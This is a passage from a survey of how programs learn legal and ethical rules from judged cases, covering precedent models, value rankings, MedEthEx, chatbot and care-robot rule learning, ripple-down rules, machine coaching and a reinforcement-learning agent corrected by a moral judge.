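|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. A | only one month abroad | permanent job abroad | home country, because of the short stay |
| Mrs. B | only one month abroad | permanent job and bank account abroad | Mrs. B, because of the job |
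| Mr. C | only one month abroad, house at home | permanent job abroad | to be decided |

The decisions about Mr. A and Mrs. B conflict on whether a job outweighs a short stay, but Mr. C must still lose. His job is the only reason in his favor, and Mr. A lost despite having a job. Mrs. B's win doesn't help Mr. C because he owns a house at home and she didn't. If he didn't own one either, the court could decide either way.

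Checking a ruling is also quick, because Canavotto proves that it is enough to compare the ruling with the precedents. This takes at most 150 comparisons if each side has won 50 precedents. Going through every pair of opposing sets of factors would take 2²⁰ comparisons, or about a million, with ten factors on each side.

When a court may decide either way but will contradict a precedent whichever it chooses, Canavotto proposes counting the defeaters and supporters of each possible ruling. One ruling is better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. In her example, every ruling for the plaintiff has one defeater and at least one supporter, while the only ruling for the defendant has two defeaters and one supporter, so the plaintiff should win. She leaves open what to do when some rulings for the plaintiff are better than some for the defendant and others are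 worse.

Counting produces a tie for trade-secret case 3. It also gives every decision equal weight, so two rulings from lower courts would outweigh one from a supreme court.

### Ranking the precedents by court and date

Real courts often use information that the factors leave out. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, higher courts bind lower ones, and a later decision can replace an earlier one. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, combine these into a procedure for choosing which precedent to follow:

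1. Keep the earlier decisions that are relevant to the new case and come from a court with authority over the court deciding it.
2. Remove those that a court with the power to do so has since overruled.
3. Remove decisions that the same court made in ignorance of a binding precedent. Lawyers call such decisions *per incuriam*.
4. From what remains, keep the decisions of the highest court, and follow the latest of them.

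Their example uses a simplified version of the English civil courts. The High Court must decide a case with factors p and q for the plaintiff and t and v for the defendant. There are five earlier decisions, listed here from oldest to newest.

| Decision | Court | Factors | Winner | Status for the new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court | p; t, v | plaintiff | relevant, but overruled by decision 3 |
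| 2 | Court of Appeal | p, r; t, v | plaintiff | not relevant |
| 3 | Supreme Court | p, r; t, v | defendant | not relevant |
| 4 | Court of Appeal | p; t, v | plaintiff | binding |
| 5 | Court of Appeal | p, q; t | defendant | binding, and later than decision 4 |

Decision 3 isn't relevant because the new plaintiff has a factor, q, that the losing plaintiff in decision 3 lacked. But decision 3 did apply to decision 4, and the Court of Appeal ignored it. Decision 4 is therefore a mistake, but the High Court can't disregard it because a lower court has no power to correct a higher one. The High Court can only note that the Court of Appeal ruled the other way in decision 5. That ruling is more recent, so the defendant wins.

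Di Florio and colleagues prove that the procedure gives a single answer whenever binding precedents remain and no two of those from the highest court are simultaneous. They treat decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, because a judge may not have had time to read the other court's reasons. If two such decisions have opposite outcomes, the procedure does not resolve the conflict.

In 2025, Di Florio and colleagues expressed the same principle in a formal logic that could eventually help verify the predictions of machine-learning systems. They describe the framework as theoretical, and both papers use constructed examples to test the principle, so we don't know how often it would settle conflicts in a large collection of real judgments.

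The procedure ranks decisions rather than factors, so a court could use it to choose between case 1 and case 2 about trade secrets, based on who decided them and when, but not to determine whether disclosure to outsiders really matters more than deception. Di Florio and colleagues justify preferring later decisions by noting that political, economic or social changes may affect how a court approaches a precedent. People who disagree about a moral case usually have no supreme court to settle it, so their disagreements must be handled another way.

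### Do the steps in between count?

The models described so far go straight from the facts to the outcome, but judges usually reason in steps. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, criticize earlier work for leaving out these steps. They represent a judgment as a chain of default rules about facts, obligations and permissions, with priorities among the rules. This lets a program reason from incomplete and contradictory precedents.

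Researchers disagree about whether the conclusions in the middle of such a chain should bind later courts. Factors at the bottom of the hierarchy are features whose presence nobody disputes. *Issues*, such as whether the information was a trade secret, are at the top, and the outcome follows from them by logic. CATO's hierarchy has several layers of *intermediate factors* in between, whereas IBP, a later program for trade-secret cases, goes directly from basic factors to issues.

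Trevor Bench-Capon argues that decisions about issues can bind later courts but decisions about intermediate factors can't. Issues appear in legislation, leading precedents and authoritative commentaries, and judges have to resolve them. Canavotto and Horty's *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* quotes him as writing that intermediate factors "do not form part of the law". Knowledge engineers added them to describe how judges had reasoned, and there is no suggestion that judges use or would recognize them. He also notes that CATO introduced them to group factors that could substitute for or cancel each other.

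Canavotto and Horty reply with the example of Jo, whose daughter Emma wants ice cream. Emma folded her clothes and did her homework, but threw toys on the floor and was inattentive in class. Jo concludes that Emma behaved well at home, because she folded her clothes, and badly at school, because she was inattentive. Jo gives her the ice cream because she thinks behavior at home matters more.

Later Max asks Jo's husband, Jack, for ice cream. Max made his bed but interrupted his teacher. If intermediate conclusions count, Jack has to say yes, because Max also behaved well at home and badly at school. If they don't, Jack can infer from Jo's decision only that folding clothes outweighs throwing toys and being inattentive. That priority doesn't cover making a bed or interrupting a teacher, so he may refuse. Canavotto and Horty think leaving out the intermediate conclusions omits Jo's actual reason.

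The two versions can also differ the other way around. Suppose Emma folded her clothes and did her homework but was inattentive. Jo decides that the homework makes her behavior at school acceptable, and grants the ice cream because Emma behaved well at home. Max then folds his clothes but is inattentive and doesn't do his homework. In the flat version, folding clothes has already outweighed inattention, so Jack must say yes. In the hierarchical version, Jack may refuse because Max, unlike Emma, misbehaved at school.

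Both sides think Jack should be free to refuse, but they explain it differently. Bench-Capon would include the homework in the flat reason, since it neutralized the inattention. Canavotto and Horty object that parents don't give ice cream as a reward for homework, because they expect children to do it anyway. Canavotto and Horty instead call the homework an *enabler*, something that lets another reason succeed without being a reason itself. The standard reason model doesn't include enablers.

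The nine secrets from the start also contain an enabler. In case e, the secret is kept even though somebody is in danger, because a responsible person is handling the danger. Handling isn't a reason to keep a secret, but if we record "confided" as the only reason, the decision implies that a confidence outranks a danger, which contradicts cases f and g. To avoid this, we have to record "confided" and "handled" together as the reason, as if handling favored secrecy. With nested exceptions, we don't have to treat handling as a reason for secrecy, because it cancels the exception for danger.

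Canavotto and Horty concede that Bench-Capon may be right about trade-secret law, in which they claim no expertise, but their claim is about normative reasoning in general. They also accept that a hierarchy has little force if the people making the decisions don't share it, but point out that the same is true of basic factors. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *Rule-based Classifier Models*, take no side in the dispute and build a classifier that can represent the intermediate steps.

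Intermediate factors let a program that learns from decisions use a ruling about clothes and inattention as a guide to a case about beds and interruptions. But if the engineers drew the hierarchy wrongly, the program would also apply their mistake to cases that no judge has considered. It would be safer to use only intermediate conclusions that the judges themselves stated.

### From factors to values

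Even a long list of precedents leaves many factors uncompared. In 2003 Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor proposed filling these gaps with values, the social purposes that a decision serves. They linked each factor to the value that a court promotes when it decides for the side the factor favors. A preference between two factors then indicates a preference between two values, which may also apply to other factors linked to those values.

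They illustrated this with three old cases about wild animals. In *Pierson v. Post*, Post was hunting a fox on open land when Pierson killed and took it. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, Keeble made his living by luring ducks to his own pond, and Hickeringill frightened them away with guns. In *Young v. Hitchens*, a fisherman was closing his net around a shoal when a rival slipped in and caught the fish. None of the plaintiffs had caught the animals. This factor promotes less litigation, because a rule that only the person who catches an animal owns it prevents many lawsuits.

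| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierson | | no possession (less litigation) | defendant |
| Keeble | livelihood (productive work), own land (property) | no possession (less litigation) | plaintiff |
| Young | livelihood (productive work) | no possession (less litigation), defendant's livelihood (productive work) | defendant |

In Bench-Capon and Sartor's account, lawyers build a theory from such material in steps:

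1. Choose the cases and factors to include. Each factor gives a default rule, such as "if the plaintiff was earning a living, find for the plaintiff".
2. Combine rules for the same side where a case contains several of their factors.
3. Where rules for opposite sides apply to a decided case, prefer the rule for the side that won.
4. Translate this preference between rules into a preference between the values behind them.
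5. Use the value preference to rank other rules that no court has compared.

Step 5 extends the theory beyond the precedents, and the result depends on which value preference we chose in step 4. Opposing lawyers may construct different theories from the same cases. Bench-Capon and Sartor compare such theories by how many decisions they explain, and by their consistency and simplicity.

### Why one decision fits several rankings

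In *Keeble*, the plaintiff's livelihood and his land both counted in his favor. The outcome would be the same whether the court thought that productive work, property, or only the two together mattered more than avoiding litigation.

Suppose that courts rank the three values strictly and decide by the highest value on which the two sides differ. There are six possible rankings, and *Keeble* rules out only the two with less litigation at the top. *Pierson* rules out none, because only one value was at stake. Neither does *Young*. Both fishermen were earning a living, so productive work cancels out, and less litigation decides for the defendant under every ranking. Four rankings therefore survive all three cases. They disagree about two invented ones:

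| Ranking, highest first | Working fisherman at sea against an idler | Landowner hunting for sport against an idler |
|---|---|---|
| work, property, less litigation | plaintiff | plaintiff |
| work, less litigation, property | plaintiff | defendant |
| property, work, less litigation | plaintiff | plaintiff |
| property, less litigation, work | defendant | plaintiff |

The plaintiff has not caught the animal in either of these cases. Decisions in both would still not distinguish the two rankings that agree throughout. To distinguish them, we would need a dispute in which work favors one side and property favors the other, such as one between a professional trapper and a landowner who hunts for sport.

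If courts weigh values instead of ranking them, even more possibilities remain. With weights of 2 for work, 2 for property and 3 for less litigation, Keeble wins 4 to 3, but the working fisherman and the landowner each lose 2 to 3. No strict ranking gives this combination of results. The same ambiguity between strict levels and weights arose with ILASP, but researchers there could ask the person another question, while a court only decides the cases that people bring to it.

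The court's reason can narrow the choice of rankings. If the opinion in *Keeble* relied only on the plaintiff's livelihood, productive work must outrank less litigation, which rules out the last ranking in the table and leaves three. The link between factors and values is also an assumption. Someone who thought the law protected Keeble's land mainly so that he could work there would link his ownership of the land to productive work, and the decision would then be no evidence of how property ranks.

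### Programs that build theories

Alison Chorley and Bench-Capon tried to automate this work. Their first program, CATE, helped people build theories by hand and test them. Their second, AGATHA (2005), builds theories itself. It starts from one case and simulates a debate between the parties, who cite precedents, distinguish them and assert preferences. Each move adds cases, factors, rules or preferences to the theory, so every point in the debate corresponds to a different theory. There are far too many theories to examine them all, so AGATHA uses heuristic search to find those that score well on measures such as simplicity and the number of cases explained.

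These experiments used 32 trade-secret cases described with CATO's factors. With so few cases, each mistake changes a theory's accuracy by about three percentage points, which makes it hard to tell a good theory from a slightly better one. A search that compares many theories on the same small set is also likely to find some that fit by luck.

Matthias Grabmair replaced the ranking of values with numerical weights in his system VJAP, which he evaluated in 2017. VJAP represents how strongly the facts of a case affect values such as protecting confidences and keeping public information free to use. For each issue, it builds arguments about whether deciding for one side would promote some values enough to justify the harm to others. It compares this trade-off with those that courts accepted in precedents. From a graph of these arguments, it computes its confidence in each outcome. It learns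 the weights by repeatedly adjusting them so that its predictions better match past decisions.

VJAP correctly predicted the outcomes of close to 80% of 121 trade-secret cases. The older IBP, which Stefanie Brüninghaus and Kevin Ashley tested in 2003, got 170 of 186 trade-secret cases right, or about 91%, without using values. The tests used different sets of cases, so the gap may partly reflect the data, but these results don't suggest that learning value trade-offs improves prediction. Any advantage of learning them would have to lie in the explanations, since VJAP also produces arguments that cite values and precedents.

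A lawyer can read and dispute those arguments, but would have more trouble with the weights. As in *Keeble*, many combinations of weights fit the same decisions, so a weight of 0.6 on confidentiality doesn't mean judges care about it to exactly that degree. It would help to know which weights stay roughly the same when the program learns from a different sample of cases.

The accuracy figures also depend on people first describing the cases. They usually take the factors from the court's opinion, which a judge writes to justify a decision already made. An opinion in favor of the plaintiff may dwell on the security measures and barely mention that the product was easy to copy. The description can therefore partly reflect the outcome, which makes prediction easier than it would be from the evidence available before the ruling. A fairer test would have people code the factors from the parties'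 filings, without knowing who won.

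## Inducing ethical principles from judged dilemmas

Researchers can describe a moral dilemma much as they describe a lawsuit, by listing the considerations on each side and recording which side won. The verdicts have to come from ethicists, teachers or survey participants, because no court supplies them.

The best-known systems of this kind start from seven *prima facie* duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross listed in 1930: keeping promises, making amends, returning favors, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. We should try to fulfill a prima facie duty, but a stronger duty can override it, so each one works as a default rule. Ross gave no general procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, and told people to use their intuition. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) object that this lets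 people do whatever they like and then justify it by declaring that the duty supporting it is the most important. They set out to learn the priorities from cases on which ethicists agree.

### One refusal in numbers

Their system, MedEthEx, deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (greatest satisfaction) on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

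Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. It would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him.

| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Difference | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The right answer, according to Anderson and colleagues, is to accept, because the decision is fully autonomous. The three differences become a positive example of one action being preferable to another. Swapping the actions reverses the signs and gives a negative example. MedEthEx learned from four such cases, shown here as the preferred action's scores minus the other's:

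| Refused treatment and reason | Preferred action | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, religious beliefs | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Relief for some symptoms of a virus, false rumor about safety | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy for a few more months, denial of the cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Removal of a large facial growth, depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

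For each case, the ILP program looks for lower bounds on the three differences that let the case in and keep every negative example out. It tends to restrict as few duties as it can. The result has four clauses, and one action is preferable to another if any of them holds:

| Clause | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
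| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

For this dilemma, the four clauses amount to a short principle. The health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any preventable harm or a large loss of benefit. We can rewrite it as a default with exceptions, where `impaired` means that the decision is not fully autonomous:

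```
accept(X) ← refuses(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) ← impaired(X), harm(X).
ab0(X) ← impaired(X), large_loss(X).
```

Now suppose the patient refuses the same antibiotic because of a false rumor. Accepting the refusal scores only +1 for autonomy, so the differences in favor of trying again are 4, 4 and −2. Clause 3 holds, so the worker should try again.

No strict ranking of the duties reproduces the four training verdicts. If autonomy always came first, the worker would have to accept the refusal of chemotherapy, and if either other duty came first, the worker would have to challenge the religious refusal. No positive weights *h*, *g* and *a* for harm, good and autonomy reproduce the verdicts either. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *g*), and the chemotherapy case requires *h* + *g* > *a*. Together they imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible for a positive *a*.

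MedEthEx's published principle can't work by weighted sums, although *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) describes the system as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duties. No set of weights reproduces the principle, partly because of the scale used to score the duties. If a fully autonomous refusal produced a difference of 7 instead of 3, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would give the same verdict as the principle's four clauses in every possible case.

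### What the four cases settled

Combining three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and whether the refusal is fully autonomous gives 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues report that the principle, learned from four of these, also gives the correct answers for the other 14. They took the correct answers from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their own team, whose views they say reflect a general consensus. Answers from an outside panel would have made a stronger test.

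Twelve of the 14 answers follow from the training cases if we assume that strengthening the reasons for an action never makes it wrong. For example, if the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably be fatal, the worker should also accept one with less at stake. That inference alone settles eight cases. The program had to guess in the other two cases, where an impaired refusal risks harm but would not reduce quality of life.

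Anderson and colleagues see the learned principle as support for Ross's view that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good. But a principle that weighs harm and benefit equally fits the four training cases just as well. Under this principle, an impaired refusal should be challenged when the differences in harm and benefit add up to at least 4. The two principles give different answers in only one of the 18 cases, an impaired refusal that risks some harm and no loss of benefit. The evidence for putting harm first therefore comes from the answer to that one case, which wasn't in the training data.

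Clause 2 would also cause trouble outside this dilemma. If one action is worse than another by 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy, each is preferable to the other under the clause. Such differences can't occur here, because the autonomy scores always differ by 2 or 3, but they could occur in other dilemmas with the same duties, and Anderson and colleagues planned to try the principle on those.

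The Andersons later built two more systems. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes EthEl, which decides about reminding elderly patients to take their medication, and GenEth, a general dilemma analyzer that has produced principles in several domains. GenEth learns through a dialogue with an ethicist. *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024) reports that GenEth's rules can pass an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares a system's answers with those of ethicists. This test measures agreement on cases that somebody has already described in the system's terms.

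### Codes of conduct for chatbots and care robots

Companies and hospitals have codes of conduct, but terms such as "honesty" and "empathy" leave open what an employee should do in a particular case. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi proposed in 2019 to learn the missing rules from judged conversations. A trainer enters a customer's request, the chatbot's answer, some facts about the answer and a verdict on whether it was unethical. An ILP system called ILED keeps a running set of rules and revises it when a new case doesn't fit. These are the first four of their six cases:

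| Case | Facts about the answer | Verdict | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence | unethical | every answer is unethical |
| 2 | has supporting evidence | acceptable | unethical if it lacks supporting evidence |
| 3 | claims customers will get fat without the product; exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | unchanged |
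| 4 | exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | acceptable | unethical if it lacks supporting evidence or spreads a false belief |

The last two cases fit the rules learned by case 4. (The rule about false beliefs should have appeared one case earlier, because the single rule in force at case 3 doesn't cover that case.)

The trainer also meant to teach the chatbot that provoking fear or sadness to manipulate customers is unethical. But the fourth verdict accepts an answer that exploits emotions, so no theory that fits the verdicts can treat exploiting emotions as enough to make an answer unethical. A reader of the two rules can notice this quickly, so readability helps even when the rules are wrong.

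The care-robot version uses negation as failure. In Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, a resident of a care home asks a robot to fetch her another resident's insulin. The robot's human teacher points out that the other resident might need it himself. From six annotated observations, three of people known not to be diabetic and three of people about whom this was not recorded, the program learned a rule that we can write like this:

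```
unethical(take_insulin_from, X, T) ← person(X), time(T), not notdiabetic(X, T).
```

The double negative makes taking insulin from someone unethical unless the robot can establish that the person isn't diabetic. The closed-world assumption is a safeguard here because it makes the robot cautious when information is missing. But the rule leaves out how badly the first resident needs the insulin, so it can't represent the conflict that makes this a dilemma.

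A second rule forbids helping residents to go out while they have COVID-19. Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri say that under this rule the robot would refuse to take a woman to the gym because she tested positive two days earlier. But the learned rule doesn't imply this, because it applies only when the positive result and the outing have the same time. In the training data, one person is positive at time 2 and goes out at time 3, and the teacher labels the outing acceptable. To refuse, the robot would need another rule about how long an infection lasts.

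Neither paper measures accuracy on new cases. The examples show that ILP can turn verdicts into rules, but they are too few and too carefully prepared to establish whether the rules would work in a real shop or care home. Dyoub and her co-authors call the scarcity of examples a major obstacle and plan to collect more.

### When the judges contradict each other

ILED fails if two people judge the same situation differently, because no rule can fit both labels. Xuemin Wang, Qiaochen Li and Xuguang Bao built a version that can continue despite such disagreements. It scores a rule by the number of examples that support it minus the number that contradict it, and keeps the rule with the higher score.

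Wang and colleagues test a case in which a teenager tells a chatbot that they are sad and want to die. Some people label restraint as the right response, and others, including malicious users, label encouragement as right. The program keeps the rule that the chatbot should restrain someone who wants to die. Wang and colleagues check it against Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics and conclude that the rule is ethical.

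For identical descriptions, the score is a majority vote. If two people recommend restraint and one recommends encouragement, the scores are 1 and −1. If two of the three are malicious, the program keeps the rule that encourages self-harm. Mistakes and acts of malice also count the same as sincere disagreements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules tend to reflect what most people accept, and suggest separate rule sets for regions with different ethical standards. That would still leave out minorities within a region.

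Their larger tests use surveillance video and sentence data, not moral judgments. On the video data, the F1 score on new examples fell from 0.93 to 0.66 when the share of labels that contradicted others rose from 0.1% to 1%. Two simpler repairs to ILED did worse, but this is still a steep drop for so few contradictions, and people's moral verdicts probably conflict far more often.

### Do people's judgments have this structure?

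All these systems assume that moral rules are defaults. Dyoub and her co-authors call this a common understanding, but it's also a claim about people that psychologists can test.

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2024), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues studied the everyday rule against cutting in line. They asked participants to judge line-cutting in various scenarios, then modeled the answers with a structure based on preferences. Lines are a good subject because everyone knows the rule but its exceptions are mostly unwritten, so participants have to work out whether an exception applies instead of recalling one. We can't learn much about euthanasia or theft from one rule about lines, though, because people may disagree about the default itself in those cases.

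Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, studied six more serious kinds of action: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying out of self-interest. They wrote 50 scenarios for each. The 101 participants, mostly French and Spanish, each answered "blame", "neutral" or "support" for 50 of the 300 scenarios, so each scenario received about 17 judgments.

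Their system, COMETH, learns from these answers in three steps:

1. It groups scenarios that describe the same action, using a language model to summarize each one.
2. Within each action, it groups scenarios that received similar proportions of the three answers. It calls these groups moral contexts. If a scenario's answers differ too much from every existing context, it starts a new one, and it merges contexts that become similar.
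3. A language model lists features that distinguish the contexts, such as "explicit consent only", and marks which scenarios have them. COMETH learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to assign scenarios to contexts, and predicts the most common answer in that context.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night. About 59% of the participants supported this, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. COMETH put the scenario in a context with 59% support, 33% neutral and 8% blame.

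The system found between four and six contexts per action. This fits the idea that circumstances can override a moral default, but some of the contexts may be noise. Morlat and colleagues set the threshold for creating a new context using artificial samples of 1,000 judgments. With 17 judgments, a standard approximation suggests that about one scenario in eight would cross that threshold by chance, even if the underlying opinions were identical. The merging step would undo some of these splits.

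Morlat and colleagues say that COMETH roughly doubles agreement with the majority, from about 30% for language models alone to about 60%, but their detailed results show a smaller improvement. Qwen 80B, the only one of their three models that always answered in the requested form, scored 44–46% alone and 57–63% with COMETH. The ranges below cover different prompts. The last column uses features that the researchers assigned by hand when they wrote the scenarios.

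| Action | Qwen alone | COMETH with Qwen | COMETH, hand-made features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% | 44% |
| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% | 74% |
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% | 90% |
| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% | 94% |
| Lying to support someone | 56–60% | 30–40% | 32% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% | 20% |

COMETH with Qwen beats Qwen alone on three actions and does worse on the other three. It does about as well on lies as guessing among three answers. Because COMETH learns weights rather than exceptions or priorities, even its good results don't show that people reason with defaults. Researchers could test whether they do by giving the same features and judgments to a rule learner such as FOLD and seeing whether it predicts new judgments as well as the weights do.

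### Who codes the duties?

The main objection to all this work is that whoever describes the cases has already made the moral judgment. In MedEthEx, the autonomy score alone decides nine of the 18 cases. Anderson and colleagues count a decision as less than fully autonomous if it rests on irrational fears or on values that are likely to change, and they regard the religious patient's decision as fully autonomous. Someone who accepted every clause of the principle but thought the patient's beliefs were irrational fears would enter +1 instead of +2, and applying the principle would then mean trying to change his mind.

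The chatbot's features are even closer to verdicts. Once a trainer has recorded that an answer "exploits emotions" or "spreads a false belief", the program has little left to learn about honesty.

Anderson and colleagues, who designed MedEthEx, reply that health workers usually know the facts they need to judge how strongly each duty is involved. The program can also guide them through questions prepared with ethicists, so that they don't have to choose the scores unaided. This should make the coding more consistent, but it also gives more influence to whoever writes the questions. The designers also limit the system to cases on which experts agree, and suggest that it pass disputed ones to the user. This limit is sensible, but experts who agree on the verdict may still disagree about the scores.

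They also plan to revise the principle whenever a new case contradicts it, following the philosopher John Rawls's method of moving back and forth between principles and cases. But the program can only change the bounds, so if the contradiction comes from a wrong score, it will adjust the principle to fit that score.

Morlat and colleagues try to keep moral judgment out of the features by instructing the language model to use only descriptive phrases and to avoid words such as "justified" or "unfair". The model still sometimes invents facts. For the farmer's scenario, it recorded an "armed attacker", although the text mentions only a stranger walking toward a barn. Whether the stranger is armed is a factual question, but the answer largely determines whether people will excuse the shooting. In another scenario, a father steals food for his starving children, and the model added that he did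 so during a disaster and took the food from neighbors, warehouses and a cafeteria.

Despite this objection, MedEthEx still has to learn from the verdicts how much harm or lost benefit justifies challenging a refusal that a coder has judged impaired. But the hand-made features in COMETH show how much the coding can matter. With the same participants' judgments, changing the features raises agreement on illegal protest from about 54% to 94% and lowers it on killing to protect from about 91% to 44%.

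As with court cases, the people who code the dilemmas shouldn't know the verdicts. If several of them coded the same dilemmas and the program learned a different principle from each coding, the principle would depend on both the coding and the verdicts. A nurse who disputes MedEthEx's advice would need to see the scores as well as the principle, because she may object only to the claim that her patient's decision was impaired.

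## Revising rules and priorities one correction at a time

A person can also teach a program while it is working, by pointing out a wrong decision and giving the reason. The reason identifies the feature that mattered, so the program doesn't have to search for it. A single correction can add a rule, an exception or a priority.

### Adding an exception where the error occurred

Paul Compton and Bob Jansen developed ripple-down rules in the late 1980s, while maintaining an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. They noticed that experts usually justify a conclusion rather than describe how they reached it, and that the justification depends on the context, such as which wrong answer the expert is arguing against. Compton and Jansen therefore limited each correction to the context in which the expert made it.

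The program stores each rule with the case that prompted it, called the rule's cornerstone case. When the program gets a new case wrong, it finds the rule that produced the answer and lists the differences between the new case and that rule's cornerstone case. The expert picks at least one difference as the reason the answer should change. The program then adds an exception to the rule, with the chosen differences as its condition, and checks the exception only when the rule applies.

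On the nine secrets, suppose the program starts with the answer "do not withhold" for everything and sees case a, then f, then e.

| Case | Program's answer | Expert's correction | Rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | do not withhold | withhold, because it was confided | withhold if confided |
| f | withhold | do not, because of the danger | exception to that rule: danger |
| e | do not withhold | withhold, because somebody is handling it | exception to the exception: handled |

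The program gets the other six cases right without further correction. Three corrections have produced the nested program that FOLD flattened into two rules. Here the nesting depends on the order of the corrections. If case e comes first and the expert again cites the confidence, the only difference between f and its cornerstone e is that nobody is handling the danger in f. The program could then learn "withhold if confided, unless nobody is handling it, unless there is no danger". This gives the same verdicts but is harder to read.

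Requiring a difference protects the cornerstone case, because the new exception can't apply to it. The conclusions for other past cases may still change, so a careful design would store those cases and recheck them. Keeping exceptions local also leads to repetition. If the program had a separate rule for withholding medical secrets, the expert would have to add the exception about danger to that rule too.

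### Machine coaching and its guarantee

In *Machine Coaching*, Loizos Michael (2019) made the exchange more like an argument. The program gives its decision and the rules that led to it. A human coach who disagrees replies with a rule that supports a counterargument, and the program adds this rule with priority over the rules it contradicts. The new rule can apply wherever its conditions hold, because it isn't tied to one branch of a tree.

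Michael proved that coaching is efficient in the sense of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. After enough interactions, the coach will, with high probability, object to only a small share of new cases. The number of interactions needed grows moderately with the size of the coach's theory and the accuracy required.

For example, suppose the coach never needs to make more than 20 corrections, and we stop once the program has handled 118 cases in a row without an objection. A theory that is wrong in more than 5% of cases has at most a 0.95¹¹⁸ chance, or about 0.24%, of getting 118 cases in a row right. The program goes through at most 21 theories, so the chance that it ends with such a theory is below 5%. Teaching ends after at most 21 × 118 cases, or about 2,500.

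This guarantee assumes that the cases keep coming from the same source and that the coach eventually runs out of corrections. A coach with fixed opinions may run out, but only if new corrections don't undo old ones. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the coach and, like FOLD-SE's limit on rare exceptions, doesn't account for how serious a mistake is.

### An agent that learns its duties from a judge

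In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed a similar procedure for reinforcement learning agents, which learn from numerical rewards, but left testing for later. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) developed the design further and built a working version.

The agent has to carry a package across a river by a narrow bridge. People walk around the area. Some fall into the water, and the agent might knock others in if it collides with them on the bridge. It can move in four directions, stand still or pull somebody out of the water.

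The agent keeps separate networks for delivering packages and for carrying out its duties. Its duties come from a theory of default rules and priorities, which is empty at first. At each step it does the following:

1. It reads the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is in the water". Each fact triggers the defaults that have it as their premise.
2. It checks which duties conflict. Every duty allows certain next actions, and two duties conflict if no action satisfies both.
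3. It looks for a *proper scenario*, a set of defaults that it can accept together. The set must contain exactly those triggered defaults that its own conclusions don't contradict and that no higher-ranked, conflicting default defeats. If several sets qualify, the agent picks one at random.
4. It acts on the chosen set. If this contains a goal, such as a rescue, the network for that goal takes over. If it contains only constraints, the agent continues its delivery while a filter blocks actions that would violate them.
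5. A moral judge looks at the action. If it violated a duty, the judge returns the duty together with the fact that is the reason for it.
6. The agent adds the rule "if this fact, then this duty", unless it already has it. It ranks the rule above *every* default it had just acted on, and adds any rankings that follow from the existing ones.

Here is one way the agent could learn both duties and their order:

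| Facts | Agent acts on | Agent's action | Judge's correction | Change to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone in the water | nothing | continues the delivery | rescue, because someone is in the water | adds the rescue rule |
| someone on the bridge | nothing | walks into the person | do not push, because someone is on the bridge | adds the rule against pushing |
| both, in conflict | the rule against pushing, chosen at random | steps aside | rescue, because someone is in the water | ranks rescue above not pushing |
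| both, in conflict | the rescue rule | rushes across and pushes the person | none | none |

Whether the rules conflict depends on the agent's route to the swimmer as well as on the facts. If the agent can reach the swimmer without crossing the bridge, it accepts and obeys both rules. In the last two rows, the agent stands directly in front of the person on the bridge, and the quickest way to the swimmer is straight ahead. The rescue network allows only that step, but the rule against pushing forbids it.

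*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) keeps this form of correction. A moral advisor, who may be a single overseer or a committee of experts, names the type of action the agent should have taken and gives a reason. A separate module uses both to refine a theory of reasons, defaults and priorities.

### Results on the simulated bridge

Dargasz first tested the agent on a seven-by-seven grid with one bridge. The networks for delivery and rescue each trained for 3,000 episodes, and the network that detects the risk of pushing someone trained on 30,000 random positions. The judge then corrected the agent for 100 episodes. Afterwards, the agent had both rules and ranked rescue first, as intended.

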